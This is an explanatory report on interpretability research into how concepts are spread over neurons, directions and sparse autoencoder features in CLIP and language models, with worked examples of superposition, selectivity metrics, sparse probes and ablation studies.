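# How concepts are distributed across neurons and dictionary features in multimodal and language models

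## Neurons, directions and dictionary features

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and passes these from layer to layer until it produces an output. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, want to know which of these numbers represent a given concept. A concept here is any category that people can name and label in text or images, such as sadness, London or a chemical element. One number might represent it, or a handful, or thousands. The answer matters to anyone who wants to detect or remove a concept in a model. Researchers disagree about it, partly because they disagree about which numbers to examine.

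### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A layer's activations are the list of numbers it produces for one input, and a neuron is one position in that list. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It then applies an activation function, here the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has a sum of −3.02 and outputs zero. In convolutional image networks, which slide small filters across the picture, most authors count a filter and its map of responses as one neuron.

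Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Each layer includes a block of neurons like those above, called the MLP. A researcher can look for a concept among the MLP neurons or in the residual stream. In this report, a "unit" is any single number that someone reads from a network and studies by itself.

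### CLIP

Much of the work on concepts in image models concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it to match pictures with captions. Its image side is either a convolutional network or a transformer, and its text side is a transformer. Each side ends in a linear map into a shared space, so pictures and sentences become vectors that one can compare by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular).

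Each training batch contains N pictures and their N captions, which gives N² possible pairs, N of them correct. Training adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the correct pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs from the internet in batches of 32,768, so each batch gave over a billion incorrect pairs. They had first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned far more slowly than with the matching task.

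Once trained, CLIP can classify pictures without further examples. Its text encoder converts each class name into a vector, and CLIP picks the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier standard network, on the ImageNet benchmark without any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 had needed. A photograph of a spider, a drawing of one and a caption about one should all have similar vectors, so the training favours activations that depend on a picture's subject more than on its colours and edges. Feucht and Bau point out that CLIP could hardly succeed at its task otherwise. It is still surprising that single neurons respond to some of these subjects.

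### Three ways to code four emotions

Suppose a layer has four neurons and must record which of four emotions a picture shows. The table gives three codes that would work, each written as the activations of neurons 1 to 4.

| Code | Anger | Sadness | Joy | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Two neurons each | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
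| All four neurons | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) | (½, ½, −½, −½) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

If each emotion has its own neuron, neuron 2 alone is enough to tell whether the picture is sad. In a code with two neurons per emotion, neuron 2 also fires for anger, so identifying sadness requires reading neurons 2 and 3 together. Some mixtures are also indistinguishable in this code, because anger and joy together give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do sadness and fear.

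When all four neurons take part, it is hard to identify the emotion from a single neuron. Neuron 1, for example, has an activation of ½ for every emotion. But one can still recover sadness exactly by multiplying each neuron's activation by its value in the sadness pattern and adding the products. This gives ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 for a sad picture and ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 0 for an angry one. Geometrically, this projects the activations onto a direction, and each emotion has its own direction.

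Ablating neuron 2, which means setting it to zero, also affects the two codes differently. In the one-neuron code, this erases sadness and leaves the other emotions unchanged. In the four-neuron code, the sadness score of a sad picture drops only from 1 to ¾, and false scores of magnitude ¼ appear for the other three emotions. An experimenter who ablated single neurons in that network would find that each had a mild effect, and might well conclude, wrongly, that the network had no clear representation of sadness.

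### The grandmother cell

Neuroscientists were debating these codes long before anyone examined the neurons in CLIP. According to Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), Jerome Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" in a 1969 lecture at MIT. He told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon who removes the cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother, then moves on to grandmother cells. Lettvin was mocking the idea that a complex concept has its own place in the brain. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea, which he called "gnostic units". The evidence for either remained indirect for decades.

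In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. They recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a small cluster of cells whose signals they could not separate. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and later the same day showed several new pictures of whatever had produced a response. Of the units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one were invariant, meaning that they responded to quite different views of one person or thing. One cell fired at all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, including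 in a Catwoman costume, a drawing of her and her written name.

The team did not claim that this was a grandmother cell, although it looks like one. Some of the signals they recorded responded to two different people. They had also tried only about a hundred pictures out of everything a patient might recognise, so if a cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find it in half an hour. The later review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021) notes that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

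*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimates the sparseness *a*, defined as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise to which a given cell responds. If a person can recognise U things, a grandmother cell, which responds to only one of them, has *a* = 1/U, and a fully distributed code has *a* = ½. From 1,425 recorded signals, the paper infers that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, with about a billion neurons in the region and 10,000 to 30,000 recognisable objects, a typical picture would activate about five million cells, and each cell would respond to 50 to 150 objects. These figures assume that the recorded cells represent objects, and the true code may be sparser because many cells near an electrode stay silent.

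Not everyone accepts that this rules out grandmother cells. *Commentary: The Value of Failure in Science* (2020), a reply to Barwich, argues that grandmother cells and the cells in the 2005 study are the same thing, because one can assign a meaning to the firing of a single such cell, which a population code by definition doesn't allow. That definition seems too strict, because an observer can learn a great deal from a cell that responds to 100 things out of 20,000 and still not know which of the 100 it is responding to. Feucht and Bau also report that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has since come to question this line of work. Researchers have still found cells of the same type in more recent recordings. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of 314 selective signals responded both to a picture and to the written name of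 what it showed.

When OpenAI (2021) announced its study *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, it compared the Halle Berry cell to a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, an artificial network. The study matched many CLIP neurons with people, regions or emotions. Artificial networks avoid the sampling problem of brain recordings because researchers can measure every neuron's response to as many pictures as the budget allows. Researchers still have to determine which code the network uses.

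### Directions and superposition

Most current work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of concept *i* and $x_i$ is the strength with which that concept is present. All three codes in the table fit this form. Only the last step has to be linear; the calculation by which a network gets from pixels to "sad" can be as crooked as it likes.

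Part of the evidence comes from older work on word embeddings, the vectors that language programs use to represent words. The vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near "queen". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports later findings of linear directions for places, dates and the truth of a statement. The design of neural networks also gives a reason to expect concepts to lie along directions. Each neuron starts with a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it can pick out such a concept in one step.

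Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. For example, steering uses a vector that changes the output when added to the activations, while a linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and is trained on labelled examples to detect a concept. The steering vector and the probe's weights are lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently if the axes are stretched, and success with one method is not automatically evidence for the other. A linear representation can also have more than one dimension. Some models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

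A layer with *n* neurons has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so if a language model represents more than *n* concepts as directions in that layer, some must overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this on a large scale. The overlaps can be small because, in high-dimensional spaces, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *n*. They still cause interference, because a readout for one concept also picks up a little of the others, but this interference is low if most concepts are absent most of the time.

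*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two concepts in one number. Sadness adds 1 to the number and joy subtracts 1, so a reading of 1 means sadness and −1 means joy. Zero should mean neither, but it also occurs when both are present, which is the only source of error. If each concept occurs independently with probability *p*, a decoder that treats positive and negative readings separately (with a ReLU for each) explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each concept's variance, or about 95% when *p* is 0.05 and 99% when *p* is 0.01. A linear readout explains half, however rare the concepts are. A poor result from a linear probe therefore does not show that the concept is missing.

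Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

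According to results that Shi and colleagues collect, the number of neurons a layer needs for a linear readout grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number stored. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore concludes that the number of concepts a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later layers read everything linearly.

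Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, that is, respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also show that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network might have one on-off neuron and face four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though the network hasn't packed in any extra directions.

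### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, give the equations in this form. An encoder computes how strongly each entry *i* of the list is active on an activation vector **x**:

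$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\text{enc}})$$

A decoder adds up the matching directions, each times its strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all the weights **w** and offsets *b* so as to minimise, on average over many inputs,

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}\|$$

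The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most $f_i$ to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and the directions long to compensate. A dictionary feature is one learned direction together with its activation. A dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

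An example with two neurons and three features can be worked out by hand. The decoder directions, all of length 1, are (1, 0) for anger, (0, 1) for sadness and (−0.6, −0.8) for joy. The encoder uses the same three directions with an offset of −0.1 for each feature, the decoder offset is zero, and λ = 0.2. The network produces the activations **x** = (2.0, 0.1), which represent strong anger with a trace of sadness.

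- Anger: 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9.
- Sadness: 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.
- Joy: −1.2 − 0.08 − 0.1 = −1.38, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The reconstruction is 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0). It misses by 0.1 on each neuron, so the squared error is 0.02. The penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, which brings the total loss to 0.40. With encoder offsets of zero, the SAE would have reconstructed **x** perfectly from anger at 2.0 and sadness at 0.1, but the penalty alone would have been 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.42. The network's activations contained a trace of sadness, and the SAE dropped it because its training objective gives the imperfect reconstruction a lower loss.

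The emotion words in this example label inputs. A unit's response to signs of anger does not show that the model feels anger, or that the person in the picture does. Templeton and colleagues urge similar caution about features for deception, because a model can represent lying without itself lying.

Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) over more powerful dictionary learning methods partly because a stronger method might find directions that the network itself cannot use. They left open whether a model is fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

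### The choice of axes

If two neurons represent anger as (1, 0) and sadness as (0, 1), rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves anger to (0.71, 0.71) and sadness to (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both emotions, so anyone who studies neurons one at a time will call them polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original numbers. Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition, in which directions overlap, because rotation can neither create nor remove overlap. The four-emotion table includes a larger example. Its last row is its first row rotated in four dimensions, so the two codes contain the same information, although one looks perfectly local and the other completely distributed.

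Whether the neuron axes mean anything therefore depends on the network. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a word embedding by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse matrix to the weights that read it, changes the individual coordinates but not the model's outputs. They say that the embedding therefore has no privileged basis, and that the same is true of the residual stream. An activation function changes this because it acts on each neuron separately. If a ReLU follows the rotation above, sadness goes from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and reversing the rotation now gives (0.5, 0.5), a blend of anger and sadness. MLP neurons and the neurons of convolutional networks have activation functions, so there is some incentive for concepts to line up with individual neurons, though they need not do so.

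In CLIP's convolutional image encoder, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The axes of the final space shared by images and captions are arbitrary, because rotating all the image and caption vectors together would leave every cosine similarity unchanged.

Yao and colleagues give a general rule that if a number changes when one rewrites a model without changing what it computes, the number describes how the model is written, not the model itself. By this rule, the number of residual stream coordinates that sadness occupies describes the choice of coordinates. Dictionary features are less tied to that choice, because if one rotates the activations, the dictionary can rotate with them, and its features fire exactly as before with the same loss. But the number of features that share a concept can instead depend on the size of the dictionary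 and the weight of its sparsity penalty.

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how networks represent concepts. In the first, some concepts have their own neurons and others are represented by combinations of neurons. In the second, every concept has its own direction, which may or may not line up with a neuron, and a large enough sparse dictionary can recover it. In the third, the units a dictionary finds are partly products of the dictionary, so whether an SAE has one feature for sadness or twenty may depend as much on its training as on how the network represents sadness.

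## How the spread of a concept over units is measured

To choose between these accounts, researchers have to count the units that take part in representing a concept, and different ways of counting can give different answers. The measurements can be arranged in a table with one row for each unit and one column for each concept. Each cell records how strongly the unit responds to the concept, or how much the model's handling of the concept changes when someone removes the unit. A row shows how selective a unit is, and a column shows how concentrated a concept is. A concept can be spread over many units even when each one is perfectly selective, as when twenty units each respond only to sadness.

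### Selectivity of a single unit

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them angry, and a unit fires on 100 texts, 90 of them angry. The unit then has 90 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP) and 910 false negatives (FN), the angry texts on which it stays silent. Precision is the share of its firings that involve anger, and recall is the share of angry texts on which it fires:

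$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{90}{100} = 0.90 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{90}{1000} = 0.09$$

Anyone who sees only the precision will call this an anger unit, but a detector built on it would miss 91% of the anger. The F1 score combines the two numbers and stays close to the lower one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.09}{0.90 + 0.09} \approx 0.16$$

Precision, recall and F1 all need a threshold above which the unit counts as firing, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen angry text activates the unit more than a randomly chosen other text, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this example, most pairs tie at zero, and the AUC is only about 0.54.

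A fifth measure, class-conditional mean selectivity, makes the same unit look almost perfect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. If the unit's activation is always either 0 or 1, these means are 0.09 and 0.0011, and its selectivity is 0.98. The score is high because the unit rarely activates on other texts, even though it is also inactive on most angry texts. The index can also miss informative units. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

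*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) found the same disagreement in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 2,239 neurons examined in one layer, 1,487 had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The paper also measured the share of a class's pictures that activated a neuron more than any picture outside the class did. The highest share for any neuron in the network was 8%.

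A difference between a unit's precision and recall can hint at what the unit responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) suggests that high precision with low recall points to a narrower concept than the one tested, such as French nouns instead of French, while low precision with high recall points to a broader concept or a polysemantic neuron. In one language model, they found a neuron that fires on most verbs but not on passive ones, a reasonable category that differs from the one they were looking for.

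For pictures, researchers can also measure whether a neuron responds in the right place. In the Network Dissection method, which Feucht and Bau describe, they compare the region where a neuron's activation is in its top 1% with the region that a segmentation model labels as, say, a bus. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Gale and colleagues report that a score of 0.04 was enough for a neuron to count as a detector. They examined the 60 pictures that most activated the highest-scoring bus neuron in each of three networks. For all three neurons, fewer than 75% of those pictures showed the same class.

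### Why the strongest activations hide recall

Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the 20 or so inputs that activate it most. For the anger unit above, all 20 might be angry texts, and it would be right to conclude that a strong activation indicates anger. But the list can't include the 910 angry texts that don't activate the unit, so it gives an idea of the unit's precision but not its recall.

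Gale and colleagues examined a neuron in AlexNet for which 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. This made it a monarch detector by a common standard of the time, which required 75%. The test set had 1,241 monarch pictures, so they give the neuron's recall in its top 60 as 5%. That figure is a little unfair, since even a perfect detector could have only 60 monarchs in its top 60. The 72 monarch pictures that did not activate the neuron at all are better evidence against the label.

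The examples that most activate a unit can also make it look more selective than it is. Gurnee and colleagues ran 10 billion tokens through a small language model and collected the 20 examples that most activated one neuron. In 16 of them, the neuron fired on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". The same neuron also fires on the second word of "prime factors" and on many other unrelated phrases. Templeton and colleagues found a milder version of this in dictionary features. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature responds most strongly to mentions of the bridge, but it also seems to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

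Recall is harder to measure because it requires examples of the concept that were not chosen for activating the unit. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to collect such examples at scale. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and ask it to write ten more of the same kind. The share of new texts that activate the feature is its sensitivity. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so the failures are mostly due to the features rather than to poorly matched texts.

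Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but Tian and colleagues had excluded about four fifths of the 10,000 features they sampled from scoring, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger.

### How the test set changes the score

Precision depends on how common the concept is in the test set. If the anger unit is tested on 1,000 angry texts and 99,000 others, with the same rate of false alarms, it fires on 110 of the others and its precision drops from 0.90 to 0.45. Recall stays at 0.09. The AUC doesn't change either, so it is easy to compare between test sets but misleading for rare concepts.

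The monarch neuron shows how misleading a high AUC can be when a concept is rare. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximises informedness, which is recall plus the share of non-monarch pictures below the threshold, minus 1. The neuron's best value was 0.82, which implies an AUC of at least 0.82. Yet around 99% of the pictures above that threshold showed something else, because only about one picture in 580 was of a monarch.

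The choice of negative examples also matters. If a test for "politician" compares politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will pass. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score.

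### Probes limited to k units

A concept that no single unit detects may still be easy to read from a few units together. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most *k* neurons. They trained probes for over 100 concepts, from programming languages to parts of speech, in seven language models, and plotted F1 as *k* fell from 256 to 1. The value of *k* beyond which F1 stops improving is roughly the number of neurons the probe needs, so one neuron is enough if F1 is already at its maximum at *k* = 1.

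Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They trained a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest, and repeated. For small *k*, they could also use an optimisation method that provably finds the best set among the neurons they kept in the first step.

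The four-neuron codes for anger, sadness, joy and fear described earlier illustrate the uses and limits of such a curve. The table gives the best F1 for sadness when the four emotions are equally common.

| Code | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | 1 | 1 |
| Two neurons each | 0.67 | 1 |
| All four neurons | 0.67 | 1 |

In the code that uses all four neurons, subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 3 gives 1 for sadness and 0 or less for the other emotions, so these two neurons are enough to identify sadness. This code has the same curve as the code with two neurons per emotion. A probe therefore gives the smallest number of units needed to read the concept, which may be well below the number that take part. For the same reason, it can leave out a neuron that only duplicates another.

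A curve that starts low and climbs is also ambiguous, because the concept may be in superposition or may be a collection of narrower concepts with their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "athlete", which a model might represent with one neuron per sport. If it does, a given athlete should activate only one of those neurons, which can be checked by looking at which neurons fire together. This check doesn't work for "living female soccer player", which a model could assemble from neurons for living people, women and soccer that all fire together. The problem is worse in larger models if they divide concepts more finely. A small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, where a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting on the internet. The probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model, although each is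 more specialised.

Since 2025, researchers have used the method mainly to score dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, chooses the *k* features whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative examples, with *k* set to 1, 2 or 5. It concentrates on *k* = 1 because a concept that maps to one feature is the easiest for people to interpret. *Feature Hedging* (2025) also looks for the single best feature. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a dictionary method whose features are more consistent across training runs. The paper uses the best one or five features on six image datasets and 113 language tasks to check that the new method has not made concepts less concentrated.

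*AdaptiveK* (2025) divides the accuracy with the top *k* features by the accuracy with all of them, and treats the ratio as a measure of concentration. The ratio overstates how much weak features contribute unless one first subtracts chance accuracy from both numbers. If guessing gives 50%, one feature 55% and all features 65%, the ratio is 0.85, although the one feature provides only a third of the improvement over guessing.

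The number of features a concept appears to need also depends on the test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran two versions of the test on the same dictionary of about 65,000 features. With SAEBench's original five datasets, accuracy rose from 0.72 with one feature to 0.85 with five. With a newer set of 113 tasks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.80, so a single feature looks much closer to sufficient. The versions also fit their probes differently, so the tasks may not fully explain the difference. Chanin found the newer version the most reliable of the scores in the audit. At *k* = 1, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is larger than noise in the newer version, compared with 0.035 in the older one.

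A good score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found directions the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. One possible reason is that a probe can choose from so many features (73,728 per dictionary for one model) that one happens to fit the labels. That feature may still be a usable detector, but it is weak evidence about how the network represents the concept.

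### Concentration of a list of effects

Suppose someone has measured the effect of each unit on one concept, for instance how far ablating that unit lowers the model's score for the word "anger". This gives a list of effects *e*, one for each unit. If none is negative, the effective number of units (also called the participation ratio) is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

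For the effects (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the sum is 1 and the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ = 1/0.52, or about 1.9. For four equal effects of 0.25, the sum is also 1 and the sum of squares is 0.25, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ = 1/0.25 = 4. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally strong units that would give the same concentration.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, compares every pair among the *n* units:

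$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2n\sum_i e_i}$$

It is 0 when all effects are equal and approaches 1 when one unit out of many has the whole effect. The next table shows how both measures change when the list also includes units unrelated to the concept.

| Effects | Effective number | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| Four of 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 96 zeros | 1.9 | 0.98 |
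| Four of 0.25 and 96 zeros | 4 | 0.96 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1,000 of 0.001 | 7.7 | 0.50 |

Units with zero effect leave the effective number unchanged but push the Gini coefficient towards 1, until it barely distinguishes one dominant unit from four equal ones. The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor choice for comparing a layer of 500 neurons with a dictionary of 65,000 features. However, a thousand tiny effects, which could easily be measurement noise, raise the effective number from 1.9 to 7.7. One remedy is to also ablate some random units and count only effects that exceed theirs. Positive and negative effects also cancel in the numerator of the effective number, so effects of (1, −1, 0.5) give a meaningless 0.11 units.

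Researchers also commonly apply entropy to both the rows and the columns of the imagined table. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, use it along the rows. They ablate a dictionary feature, record the absolute change in the model's score for each of six emotions, and divide each change by the total to get shares $p_e$. The entropy $-\sum_e p_e \log p_e$ is low if the feature mostly affects one emotion. For the columns, they call an emotion more concentrated if it has fewer selective features with a stronger average effect. The number of selective features depends on the threshold for counting them, which the effective number doesn't need.

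### Ablating units singly and together

Adding up the effects of individual units assumes that the units work independently. A model might compute its anger score from two neurons, both with an activation of 1.

| How the model computes the score | Effect of ablating neuron 1 | Effect of ablating neuron 2 | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
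| Product of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model takes the larger of the two neurons' activations, each neuron is a backup for the other. Ablating either one alone has no effect, so single ablations miss both, and the effective number is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If the model multiplies the activations, the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. Comparing the sum of the single effects with the joint effect shows whether the units are redundant, independent or dependent on one another.

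Shu and colleagues rank features by their individual effects, ablate the top *k* together for values of *k* from 1 to 30, and keep the smallest *k* at which the combined effect stops growing. This method detects partial redundancy, but it would miss two features that can fully replace each other, because neither would have a large enough effect alone to rank high. They also group features by the texts that activate them, to see whether many weak features are copies of one signal or respond to different kinds of the same emotion.

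Redundancy may be one reason why single neurons seem less important in large models. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that respond to French one at a time, prediction error on French text rose by an average of 8% in a model with about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in a model with about 524,000. In image networks, some concepts depend noticeably on one neuron, while others are spread over several. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier that lost 9 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on ski resorts when researchers ablated a single "snow" neuron. In a network that generates pictures of churches, the researchers removed over half of the tree pixels by ablating twenty "tree" neurons together.

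The measured effect also depends on what value replaces the activation. In the code where all four neurons take part in every emotion, neuron 1 has the same activation for every emotion. Setting it to zero lowers every emotion score by ¼, while setting it to its mean would change nothing. In image classifiers, however, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. Effects from studies that use different replacements are therefore not directly comparable.

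An ablation can damage a concept just by damaging the whole model. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, check for this by choosing neurons for one emotion, ablating them, and measuring accuracy on that emotion and the others. They ablated 0.5% of the neurons at a time. When they chose the neurons that fired most often for an emotion, one model's accuracy fell by about 35 points on both that emotion and the others. When they instead chose neurons by how much more often they fired for their top emotion than for the runner-up, accuracy fell by about 15 points on the top emotion and rose slightly on the others.

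Choosing neurons by entropy worked less well than choosing them by margin. This may be because entropy ignores how often a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of angry speech and nothing else has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but a margin of only 0.001.

Some dictionary benchmarks also rely on ablation, with less success. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most relevant to one class and compares the damage to a probe for that class with the damage to probes for other classes. Another benchmark trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much removing gender-related features reduces the bias. Chanin found that both scores could get worse as a dictionary trained for longer, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

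### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues measured the class selectivity of units in three image classifiers and then ablated the units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that methods built around highly selective units may be misleading. They cautioned that they had tested selectivity only for the classes in the training data, not for other features. Researchers disputed their conclusion for years.

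*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) summarises several replies that questioned the use of single ablations. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to help. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes that benefit as mild. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a class-selective unit lowers accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class for which the unit is selective. Morcos and colleagues had measured overall accuracy, which can hide these losses when accuracy on other classes rises.

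Leavitt and Morcos then added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises average selectivity, to compare networks that had learned different amounts of it. Penalising selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by over 2%. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single neurons to other directions, and found that it had fallen there too. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds, however, that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

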